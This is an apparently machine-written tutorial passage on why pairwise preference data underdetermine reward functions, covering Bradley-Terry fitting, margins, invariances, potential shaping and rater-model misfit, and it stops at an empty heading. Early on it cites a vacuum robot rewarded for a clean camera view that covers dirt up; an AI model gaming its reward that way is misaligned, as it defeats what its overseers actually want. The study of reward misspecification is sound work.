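# Why preference data do not determine a reward function, and how priors and margins choose one

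## How a utility function is learned from binary preferences

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that works from comparisons. A person looks at two options and picks the better one. After many such choices, an algorithm fits a utility function, which gives each option a number, so that the options people picked score higher than the ones they turned down. The options can be anything a person can compare, such as items in a list, paths of a robot arm, pictures, or a language model's answers to the same question. The label on each pair is binary, so it records which option won but not by how much.

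Engineers usually learn a utility function in order to train a policy, the rule by which a robot or program chooses its next action. They train the policy with reinforcement learning, which adjusts it by trial and error until its behavior scores highly under the utility function. A utility function used this way is called a reward function, or a reward model when it is a neural network.

### From comparisons to a policy

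Reward functions are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up. In cancer treatment, a patient's death ought to count as infinitely bad, but infinite rewards break the standard algorithms, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite number. People also find it hard to give exact ratings. Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is better.

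However, each label carries at most one bit of information, as Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. They describe a robot that serves drinks. The customer may care about which drink arrives, its temperature (which changes if the arm passes over the stove), and the risk that the arm knocks a pan handle. A single choice between two trajectories combines all these concerns into one answer.

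In Wirth and colleagues' general procedure, the current policy produces a batch of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. An expert compares two of them and says which is better. The algorithm then refits the utility function to all the comparisons so far, improves the policy against the new function, and starts another round. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence for language models. Developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on example answers, collect labels on pairs of responses, fit a reward function to the labels, and use reinforcement learning to make high-reward responses more likely. One sample prompt is a request for advice on answering a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response is a polite apology with an explanation, and the rejected one is advice to tell the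 professor that the student was busy.

Learning a utility function is useful because the function can score options nobody has compared, but the method can also go wrong on those options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that the algorithm fits the function to comparisons but the agent then maximises it, which may produce a suboptimal policy. Two functions can fit the comparisons equally well and still lead to policies of different quality when maximised.

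### Linear utility and feature differences

The simplest useful family of utility functions is linear. Someone first describes each option x by a list of numbers, its feature vector φ(x). The utility is then a weighted sum of the features:

u(x) = w · φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x)

The features stay fixed and the algorithm learns only the weights w. For a robot path, Wilde and colleagues suggest features such as collisions with objects and distance to the goal. In autonomous driving, according to *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021), engineers typically code the features by hand, and the algorithm learns from comparisons how much weight a particular user puts on each. Katz, Maleki and colleagues warn that a poor set of features gives a model that fails to capture what the user wants, so they add features learned by a neural network.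 Robotics researchers still start from the linear form. For example, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) scores a trajectory by adding up the features of its states and multiplying by a weight vector of length at most 1.

A comparison between A and B bears on the utility difference, the utility of the preferred option minus that of the rejected one. In the linear case this has a convenient form:

u(A) − u(B) = w · φ(A) − w · φ(B) = w · (φ(A) − φ(B))

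The fit uses only the difference between the two feature vectors, so whatever A and B have in common cancels. If both robot paths cross the stove once, the comparison gives no evidence about how much the customer minds the robot crossing the stove. A learner could keep one difference vector per label and discard the original feature vectors without changing the fit.

Language-model reward models also compute a linear utility in their last step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the typical recipe: take a pre-trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token, and attach a linear projection from the final hidden state (the network's internal vector of numbers) to a single score. The hidden state serves as the feature vector. This is equivalent to a linear utility with fixed features only if the developers freeze the rest of the network. Otherwise training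 also changes the features, and the data constrain the function even less directly.

### Four options and two labels

A small example shows most of what can go wrong. It has four options, each with two features, and a utility function with two weights, (a, b).

| Option | Features | Utility | Utility with weights (3, 2) | Utility with weights (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 0) | 2a | 6 | 4 |
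| Q | (0, 1) | b | 2 | 3 |
| R | (0, 2) | 2b | 4 | 6 |
| S | (1, 0) | a | 3 | 2 |

The dataset has two labels, P beats Q and R beats S. Subtracting the rejected option's features from the preferred option's gives (2, −1) for the first pair and (−1, 2) for the second. A weight vector (a, b) therefore fits both labels when 2a − b > 0 and 2b − a > 0.

The options could be answers to a medical question, with the first feature counting useful facts and the second counting warnings. The rater prefers two facts to one warning, and two warnings to one fact. We don't know whether S beats Q, meaning whether one fact is worth more than one warning, because nobody has asked the rater to compare them.

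### Training error

A crude test of a utility function is its training error, the share of training preferences that it orders wrongly. The weights (3, 1) give R a utility of 2 and S a utility of 3. They order R and S wrongly but P and Q correctly, so their training error is one half. The weights (3, 2) order both pairs correctly, so their training error is zero. Preference data are separable if some function in the model class orders every pair correctly, so the two labels in this example are separable.

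Real preference data are messier. *OR Else* (2026) describes a small reward model trained on 8,000 preference pairs. The model, a head of about a million trainable parameters on top of a frozen one-billion-parameter Llama model, ordered 60–61% of its own training pairs correctly after three passes over the data. A larger network might have ordered many more correctly, but some of the error in such datasets comes from the labels. Kaufmann and colleagues cite 2022 work on instruction-following models in which labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, even after a screening procedure. If two raters give opposite labels to the same pair, every utility function gets one of the labels wrong.

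Training error also depends only on the sign of each utility difference, so a difference of 0.001 in the right direction counts as fully correct.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the logistic loss

Raters contradict themselves and each other, so learning from their labels requires an assumption about how utilities turn into labels. The most popular assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the objective based on this model the most common one for reward models.

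Zeng and colleagues derive the model from a picture of a noisy judge. The judge perceives the utility of each option plus a random error and picks whichever sum is higher. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of preferring A to B works out as

P(A beats B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal utilities give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 4 gives about 98%. Gumbel errors are a convenient choice because they lead to a closed formula. Kaufmann and colleagues list other functions that could replace σ. Any replacement must at least rise with the utility difference and make the probabilities of "A beats B" and "B beats A" add up to one.

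The model also assumes that a preference between two items depends only on their individual quality, not on any interaction between them. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states this assumption explicitly when applying the model to pairs of generated images. Without it, an image's score would not be enough to predict how it fares against every other image.

Fitting then means choosing the utility function under which the observed labels are most probable. In practice the algorithm minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, the logistic loss, which for one pair is

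loss = −log σ(u(preferred) − u(rejected))

and for a dataset is the sum or average over pairs. Zhao describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which is accurate, and it means that anyone who knows logistic regression already knows most of the mathematics. The loss for a pair is log 2, about 0.69, when the two utilities are equal. It shrinks towards zero as the preferred option pulls ahead and grows without limit as it falls behind.

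With weights (3, 2), the utility differences in the example are 4 for P over Q and 1 for R over S. The logistic losses are about 0.02 and 0.31, which total 0.33. With weights (2, 3), the differences are 1 and 4, so the total loss is exactly the same. Both weight vectors also have zero training error, but (3, 2) ranks S above Q, while (2, 3) ranks Q above S.

### Margin and normalised margin

Training error does not depend on the size of utility differences, so a separate measure is needed. The margin of a utility function is its smallest utility difference over the training pairs. For (3, 2), the differences are 4 and 1, so the margin is 1. If the margin is positive, the function orders every training pair correctly; if it is negative, the function gets at least one wrong.

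Doubling the weights from (3, 2) to (6, 4) doubles every utility and raises the margin from 1 to 2, but it doesn't change the ranking of the options. Dividing the margin by the length of the weight vector removes this effect. The length of (3, 2) is √(3² + 2²) = √13, or about 3.6, so its normalised margin is 1/3.6, or about 0.28, and (6, 4) has the same normalised margin. Some papers fix the length in advance. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), for instance, allows only weight vectors of length 1, so the margin and the normalised margin are equal.

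### What more data would and would not settle

The weights (3, 2) and (2, 3) fit the two labels equally well because the dataset is so small. More comparisons of S and Q would show which weights are the true ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, S wins about 73% of the time if the true weights are (3, 2) and about 27% of the time if they are (2, 3).

Adding 10 to each of the four utilities that (3, 2) produces gives P 16, Q 12, R 14 and S 13. The utility difference between any two items stays the same, whether or not the pair is in the dataset, so the probability of every possible label is unchanged. No number of comparisons could show which of the two functions is right. A change to the utility function that leaves the distribution of the data unchanged is called an invariance. A feature of the utility function is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it.

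These two problems need different remedies. Zeng and colleagues write that the reward function that maximises the likelihood of the preferences is generally not unique, but that knowing the reward of one reference action makes it unique. Fixing one value removes the added constant, but it does not determine which of S and Q is better. The weights (3, 2) and (2, 3) both give an option with features (0, 0) a utility of zero, yet they rank S and Q in opposite orders.

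When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each label without noise rules out the weight vectors on one side of a flat boundary. Wilde and colleagues call what remains after all the labels the feasible set. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses preference queries to shrink this set step by step and returns a whole polytope (a many-sided solid, in as many dimensions as there are features) of weight vectors consistent with every answer. Zhao gives a language-model example in which a rater prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. This label is not enough to determine how much the rater valued caution or concision, and finding out would require comparisons between other answers.

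If a user is willing to answer more questions, a robot can ask about S and Q directly. Wilde and colleagues have their robot choose each question to learn as much as possible from the answer. A team that trains a reward model on a finished dataset can't ask more questions, so it must use something other than the labels to choose between (3, 2) and (2, 3).

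## What unlimited preference data can and cannot determine

Even if the team could ask about any pair of options and repeat each question as often as it liked, it might not learn the utility function. How close it gets depends on how the rater makes mistakes, and a rater who never makes any can be less helpful than one who sometimes does.

### Comparisons without noise give only an order

A perfectly consistent rater who prefers A to B and B to C gives the same answers every time, and a learner can infer only the ranking A, B, C from them. Utilities of (1, 0.9, 0), (1, 0.1, 0) and (1000, 3, −7) all fit these answers. Applying any strictly increasing function to the utilities leaves every label unchanged. Economists call the ranking ordinal information and the sizes of the differences between utilities cardinal information.

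A ranking is enough to pick the best item from a list, but not to choose between options with uncertain outcomes. Suppose the choice is between getting B for certain and a coin flip between A and C. Expected utility theory, the orthodox view according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, recommends the option with the greatest expected utility. The coin flip is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 under both of the first two functions. B is worth 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second, so B is better under the first and the coin flip is better under the second. The two functions agree on every comparison among A, B and C, so no number of such comparisons would show which is right. Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, so a policy faces this kind of choice whenever an action has an uncertain outcome.

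John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern avoided the problem in the 1940s by asking about gambles. Suppose we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. We then offer the person a choice between B for certain and a gamble that pays A with probability p and C otherwise, and adjust p until the person is indifferent. The gamble's expected utility is p, so u(B) = p. Someone who is indifferent at p = 0.9 has the first utility function, and someone who is indifferent at p = 0.1 has the second. Only the two starting values are arbitrary, so preferences over gambles that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency axioms determine utility up to u′ = cu + d, where c is any positive number and d is any number.

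### Noise makes differences measurable

Preference datasets rarely contain gambles. They do contain mistakes, and under the Bradley-Terry model mistakes carry cardinal information. If B beats C in a share p of a very large number of labels, then

u(B) − u(C) = log(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log odds of the choice. If A, B and C have utilities (1, 0.9, 0), raters choose A over B about 52% of the time and B over C about 71% of the time. With (1, 0.1, 0), the two percentages swap. Repeated labels on the same pairs therefore distinguish the two functions, while a perfect rater's labels would be the same for both because both rank A above B above C.

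In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) make this point for trajectories and warn that it depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If a rater mislabels one pair in ten, however large the difference, the better option wins 90% of the time in every pair, and the frequencies again give only an order. Subtler changes to the noise matter too. If A beats B 73% of the time and C beats D 98% of the time, the logistic function makes the second utility difference four times the first, while the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which has normally distributed errors, makes it about 3.4 times. The labels are identical in both cases, so some of the cardinal information comes from the assumed form of the noise.

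Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls an older objection from economics. Leonard Savage warned against confusing the von Neumann-Morgenstern function with utility in riskless situations, and Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Reward learning is open to this criticism because it measures utility differences by error rates in choices between sure things, then maximises expected utility over uncertain outcomes. A rater may seldom confuse B with C because the difference is easy to see, even though it matters little. The Bradley-Terry model does not guarantee that such a rater would accept the gambles with the highest expected fitted utility.

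### Constants that no comparison can fix

Even with the right noise model, preference data do not determine an added constant in the reward. In language-model data, this constant can differ for each prompt, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Let r(x, y) be the reward of answer y to prompt x. As Zhao points out, adding any function c(x) of the prompt to r(x, y) leaves every preference probability unchanged, because c(x) cancels from the difference between the two rewards. A reward model could add 50 to the reward of every answer to a tax law question, subtract 50 from that of every answer to a cooking question, and fit the data exactly as well.

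This turns out not to affect the trained policy. Developers usually maximise expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies both the exponential and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/λ), so the policy stays the same. Direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model, relies on this cancellation to avoid computing Z(x). The constants do matter to someone who compares scores across prompts, for example to discard every answer that scores below 2.

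Per-prompt constants are a special case of something more general. Draw a dot for each option and a line between any two options that raters have compared. The result is the comparison graph, and a connected component is a set of dots that one can travel between along the lines. Within a component, unlimited data determine every utility difference, because differences add up along a path. Between components there is no path, and each component can have its own constant. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, accordingly define identifiability relative to the graph. If the graph is connected, one constraint, such as requiring the utilities to sum to zero, makes them unique. (Whether a finite dataset gives finite estimates also depends on which options won.)

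The four-option example has two components, P–Q and R–S. Suppose the true weights are (3, 2). Unlimited labels would show that P leads Q by 4 and that R leads S by 1. Utilities of 6, 2, 4 and 3 for P, Q, R and S match these gaps exactly, but so do 6, 2, 14 and 13. P ranks above both R and S in the first set and below both in the second.

That holds if the learner ignores the features. With a linear utility, the same two numbers give two equations, 2a − b = 4 and 2b − a = 1, whose only solution is a = 3 and b = 2. So S beats Q, although nobody has compared them. Noiseless labels would not have been enough, since the weights a = 2 and b = 3 fit them equally well.

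The features connect the two components only if the linear form is right. Suppose a fact is worth 4.5, the first warning is worth 5, and a second warning adds only 0.5. Then P, Q, R and S have utilities of 9, 5, 5.5 and 4.5. P still leads Q by 4 and R still leads S by 1, so the labels have the same distribution, but now Q beats S. The linear model would still rank S above Q, with no uncertainty about the ranking.

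Which weights can be learned depends on which features differ within pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the general rule that comparisons identify only the directions in parameter space that change reward differences. A feature that is always equal for the two options in a pair, such as the length of the prompt, can have any weight. Language-model reward models depend on shared features even more than the toy example does, because nearly every prompt and answer is unique. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that these models' utilities are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If a dataset compares poems only with poems, a poem's score relative to a piece of code depends mostly on the model's architecture and training.

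### The unknown scale

The formulas so far fix the rater's consistency in advance. If raters can be more or less consistent, the model needs another parameter:

P(A beats B) = σ(β(u(A) − u(B)))

A large β describes a rater who almost always picks the better option, and β = 0 describes one who picks at random. The label probabilities depend only on the product of β and the utility difference, so weights (3, 2) with β = 1 give the same probabilities as weights (6, 4) with β = ½. Setting β to 1, as is usual, therefore measures utility in units of the rater's noise.

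If β is unknown but the same for the whole dataset, the only additional ambiguity is in the reward's scale. Noise that varies between responses creates more ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response both a mean reward and its own noise level, and proves that preferences alone cannot determine the two functions. To resolve this, it adds anchors, which are judgements of single responses against fixed thresholds.

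Multiplying r by a positive constant does not change which policies maximise expected reward, but it does change the KL-regularised policy above, where doubling r has the same effect as halving λ.

### Potential shaping in sequential tasks

In a robot task the options are trajectories, while the reward function scores single steps. This opens up a less obvious invariance. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The return G of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Now choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero for terminal states, and define a new reward function:

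R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called potential shaping. The agent gains γΦ for entering a state and loses Φ for leaving it. If γ = 0.9 and the potential is 10 in the kitchen and zero elsewhere, a robot that steps from the hall into the kitchen gains an extra 9. If it leaves on the next step, it loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the total is zero. If it stays forever, it loses 1 on every later step, and the discounted sum of those losses is also 9.

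In general the intermediate terms cancel. For a fragment ζ of n steps that starts in s₀ and ends in sₙ,

G′(ζ) = G(ζ) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

For an infinitely long trajectory, the middle term goes to zero, which leaves G − Φ(s₀). If the potential has the same value k in every starting state, shaping subtracts k from the return of every complete trajectory, so no comparison between them changes. Skalse and colleagues call this k-initial potential shaping.

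They then work out which changes to R leave each kind of comparison data unchanged. Their theorems assume finitely many states and actions, a known discount rate, unlimited data, and labels generated by the exact process the learner assumes. For noisy raters, that process is the Bradley-Terry model with the return G as the utility and a known β. In every case, the data do not determine the rewards for steps that can never occur, so the table omits them.

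| What the rater compares | Theorem | Reward functions R′ that fit the same data as R |
|---|---|---|
| Any two possible fragments, with noise | 3.8 | R′ = R only |
| Complete trajectories from starting states, with noise | 3.9 | R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = k at every start |
| Any two possible fragments, without noise | 3.10 | Always R′ = cR with c > 0. In some environments, any R′ that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
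| Complete trajectories, without noise | 3.11 | At least R′ = c(R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)), with c > 0 and Φ = k at every start; possibly more |
| Lotteries over complete trajectories, without noise | 3.12 | Exactly R′ = c(R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)), with c > 0 and Φ = k at every start |

Theorem 3.8 is surprisingly strong because it leaves not even an added constant in the reward undetermined. This result holds because the theorem allows comparisons between fragments of any length, including a single step against an empty fragment. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so the log odds of that comparison equal β times the step's reward. In practice, raters are not asked to compare one step of a robot's path with an empty fragment. Theorem 3.9 uses complete trajectories, which is closer to what a team might do.

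Theorem 3.12 is the von Neumann-Morgenstern result in a sequential setting. Skalse and colleagues show that rescaling the return G by a positive factor c and shifting it corresponds to scaling R by c and applying k-initial potential shaping. The result differs from Theorem 3.9 only by the factor c. Comparisons with noise of a known form therefore determine everything about R that preferences over gambles do, and also fix its scale.

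### When an ambiguity matters

An engineer doesn't need the one true reward function if all the candidates lead to the same result. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate with unlimited sampling, and let g(R) be whatever the engineer wants to compute from it, such as the set of optimal policies. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for that use if, for every pair of reward functions,

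f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Potential shaping preserves which policies are optimal, as Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. The k-initial kind also preserves the ranking of all policies, because it lowers the expected return of each one by the same k. The full ranking matters because practical reinforcement learning often stops short of the best policy. Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories are therefore enough for training in a fixed environment, if the assumptions hold.

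Noiseless comparisons of fragments can fail the test. A change to the rewards that preserves their order may still change which of two actions with uncertain outcomes has the higher expected return, as in the coin-flip example. An inconsistent rater's choices would have removed this ambiguity.

The answer can also change when the engineer moves the reward function to a new environment. Suppose a robot learns in a house with a locked door and then works in one where the door is open. The training data did not constrain the rewards for anything behind the door. Skalse and colleagues note that if the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned rewards mostly reflect the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others.

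Theorem 4.2 in the same paper is a stronger negative result for data that depend only on the average reward over an action's possible outcomes, such as demonstrations by a noisily rational expert. Wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward function learned from such data can imply any expected rewards. Noisy trajectory comparisons avoid this particular problem because the rater sees which outcome occurred.

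### Summed reward or regret

All of these results assume that raters judge a trajectory by its summed reward, also called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people do this. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it. In the second, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

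Knox and colleagues propose that raters respond to regret. The regret of a step is the best expected return available in the state minus the best expected return still available after committing to the chosen action:

regret(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

A clip's regret is the sum of the regrets of its steps, and the rater prefers the clip with less regret, subject to logistic noise. A clip whose actions are all optimal has zero regret, even if chance led to a bad outcome.

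In one of their counterexamples, an agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky action that wins r with probability one half and loses 10 otherwise. If r = 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and is optimal. If r = 9, it is worth −0.5 and the safe action is optimal. A noiseless rater who goes by summed reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the labels do not determine which action is optimal. A rater who goes by regret prefers the risky action when r = 11, whether it wins or loses, and prefers the safe action when r = 9.

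Given unlimited labels, logistic noise would separate the two cases. With β = 1, a rater going by summed reward would pick safety over winning about once in 60,000 labels if r = 11, and about once in 8,100 if r = 9. A team with only a few thousand labels would probably see no such choices in either case, so it couldn't tell the two apart.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based preferences always identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, with or without noise. They also find that preferences based on summed reward can fail to do so, even with noise. If the two clips in every pair have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no comparison. In a task that gives −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 makes each step worth +1, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. This does not contradict Theorem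 3.8, which depends on comparisons between clips of different lengths, and these datasets contain none. Knox and colleagues suspect that the common practice of forcing every episode to last equally long is partly a response to this problem.

The evidence that people judge by regret is promising but narrow. Knox and colleagues collected preferences from online workers about a delivery vehicle in a grid world. The regret model predicted those preferences better than summed reward did, and led to better policies. But the task was deterministic and easy to understand, so workers could plausibly recognise a good move.

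*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) considers a rater who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly but wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that exiting on the left brings the robot back on the right. The rater will prefer a path to the left. A learner that assumes the rater judges by regret and has correct beliefs will infer that there is something valuable on the left. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its summed reward plus the rater's own estimate of the reward that will follow from the final state. Under their axioms, if a reward function and a value estimate together fit the rater's preferences, that reward function expresses the rater's actual goals, even if the rater's beliefs are false.

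Which preference model to use is still an open question. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between summed reward and regret so that it can assume less about what raters know of the environment. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to train people to give preferences that match the chosen model. It also explains that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler to fit and much existing research builds on it.

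### When raters do not follow the model

A team can fit the Bradley-Terry model to any set of labels, whether or not the raters follow the model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that with unlimited data, the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If the model is wrong, the learned utilities therefore depend on which pairs the team chose to collect.

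The model can be wrong when the raters are a mixed group. Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise labels cannot identify the hidden types of rater, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers. Fang and colleagues report that pairwise comparisons are sometimes enough. Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models are not always identifiable, but a mixture of two is identifiable for almost all parameter values if there are at least five options and raters compare every pair.

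Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies a different failure. Raters have limited time, and some differences between answers take more effort to notice than others. Xing writes the log odds of preferring option i to option j as

ℓᵢⱼ = ηᵢⱼ + βᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)

Here u is the utility the rater would assign after careful thought. The multiplier βᵢⱼ measures attention and can differ from pair to pair, and the default ηᵢⱼ covers influences such as the order of presentation. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with an unknown scale.

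Unequal attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A, B and C have true utilities 2, 1 and 0, and that A beats B in 60% of labels, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 88%. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A because B's much larger lead over C outweighs A's narrow lead over B.

If utilities alone generated these labels, the log odds would sum to zero around any cycle, since (uA − uB) + (uB − uC) + (uC − uA) = 0. Here they sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so something else must have affected the labels. Xing applied a test of this kind to 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, against an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). This is evidence that no single score per model generated the votes.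 The misfit was tiny, though, at about 0.003 bits per comparison, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half wins. The votes also pool many prompts and people, which could produce cycles even if nobody's attention lapsed.

Passing the cycle test would not prove much either. If raters generally like a familiar format, and this adds bᵢ to the value they give option i, the defaults are bᵢ − bⱼ. These sum to zero around every cycle, so the model fits perfectly while learning βuᵢ + bᵢ.

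Xing's Proposition 3 shows that any utilities u, combined with any non-negative attention multipliers β, can reproduce any observed log odds ℓ exactly if the defaults are set to ηᵢⱼ = ℓᵢⱼ − βᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ). Suppose A beats B in 73% of labels, so that the log odds are about 1. A could be better by 1 with the rater's full attention (β = 1), better by 10 with a difference that is hard to see (β = 0.1), or worse by 2 with full attention and a default of 3 in its favor. More labels would make the 73% estimate more precise but would not distinguish between these cases.

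Ruling out defaults forces the utilities to agree with the majority in every pair, but a free multiplier for each pair still lets the differences between utilities have any size. The team therefore learns only how the options rank, as it would from a rater who never made mistakes.

The proposition is this strong because it lets attention and defaults vary without restriction. A team can rule out some of this variation, such as by randomising the order of the answers so that position effects average out. It can't do the same for a rater's liking for long or confident answers, because length and confidence are properties of the answers themselves. Xing concludes that neither a prior, nor a larger model, nor more labels of the same kind can recover the true utilities on its own. A prior would still favour some of these explanations over others, but they all give the data the same probability,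 so their relative odds after a million labels would be the same as in the prior.

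## Why fitting every preference leaves many solutions and tiny margins

In the four-option example, unlimited labels would determine a single weight vector if the linear model and the Bradley-Terry model both held, but the actual dataset has only two labels. A learner that looks only for zero training error could choose any weight vector from a whole region, including some for which the preferred option scores barely higher than the other.

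### The cone of error-free weights

The label "P beats Q" requires b < 2a, and "R beats S" requires b > a/2. On a graph with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, the points that satisfy each inequality lie on one side of a line through the origin. The points that satisfy both form a wedge about 37 degrees wide, or roughly a tenth of all directions. The line a = b splits the wedge in half, with S beating Q below the line and Q beating S above it.

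The same construction works with any number of features. Let d₁, …, dₘ be the feature differences, preferred minus rejected, for the m training pairs. The weights w make no errors if

w · dᵢ > 0 for every pair i

Each condition keeps half of the space, and these halves overlap in a cone, a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its points. The inequality has to be strict because w = 0 would fit any dataset if ties counted as correct. Similarly, an all-zero reward explains any behavior in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from an expert's actions.

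More labels can narrow the cone of solutions, but with two or more features they never reduce it to a single direction. A solution satisfies a finite number of strict inequalities, so any small enough change to the weights leaves all of them true.

### How small the margin can get

Suppose w makes no errors, and multiply it by a positive number c. The utility difference for pair i becomes

(cw) · dᵢ = c(w · dᵢ)

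which is still positive, so cw makes no errors either. Its margin is c times the old one, and c can be as small as one likes. The weights (0.003, 0.002) fit both labels with a margin of only 0.001, although their normalised margin is still 0.28.

The normalised margin can also be arbitrarily small. Take a non-zero weight vector w₀ on the edge of the cone, where at least one training pair is tied and none is in the wrong order. Take any error-free w₁ and mix the two:

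w(t) = (1 − t)w₀ + t w₁, with t between 0 and 1

For pair i, the utility difference is (1 − t)(w₀ · dᵢ) + t(w₁ · dᵢ). The first term is never negative and the second is positive, so w(t) fits every preference. If w₀ gives both options in a pair the same utility, only the second term is left, and it shrinks to zero as t does. The length of w(t) approaches the length of w₀, which is not zero. The normalised margin therefore goes to zero, and rescaling w(t) can't increase it.

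In the example, (0.5, 1) lies on the edge of the cone and ties P with Q. Moving slightly inside the cone to (0.501, 1) gives utilities of 1.002 for P, 1 for Q, 2 for R and 0.501 for S. These utilities match both labels, but P beats Q by only 0.002, and the normalised margin is about 0.0018.

The weights (1, 0.501), near the opposite edge, also make no errors. With them, S scores 0.499 higher than Q, while with (0.501, 1), Q scores 0.499 higher than S. Nobody has compared S and Q, yet each function separates them by about 250 times its smallest lead on a compared pair.

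Wirth and colleagues raise a similar concern about learning a policy directly. A policy satisfies a preference if it makes the preferred trajectory more probable than the rejected one, but they warn that this is typically not enough because the difference can be infinitesimal. Some methods therefore require the difference to exceed a threshold. Most use a continuous loss instead of counting errors, and the logistic loss favors larger differences on the training pairs.

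### Features that the labels never test

Suppose the four medical answers have a third feature, which is 1 if the answer is a bulleted list and 0 if it is prose. P and Q are prose, and R and S are lists. The feature differences are now (2, −1, 0) and (−1, 2, 0). The third weight doesn't affect either comparison, so the weights (3, 2, c) fit both preferences for any c, positive or negative.

That weight matters as soon as the function scores something new. Let T be a list with no facts and no warnings, so that its utility is c. If c = 100, T beats P by 100 to 6. If c = −100, T comes far behind P. The training pairs have the same utility differences in both cases. (The normalised margin does change, from 0.28 to about 0.01, because the extra weight makes the vector longer.)

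A feature can also differ within every pair and still have an undetermined weight. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. If the reward has one weight for size and one for redness, the labels require only that they add up to more than zero. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and even (−1, 2) all fit. If the robot later has to choose between a large blue box and a small red one, the first set of weights favors the large box and the other two favor the small one.

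A set of m comparisons can test at most m independent directions in weight space. A large dataset may test every direction at least a little, but if a feature differs in just a few pairs, only those pairs' labels provide direct evidence about its weight.

### Why held-out accuracy can miss the problem

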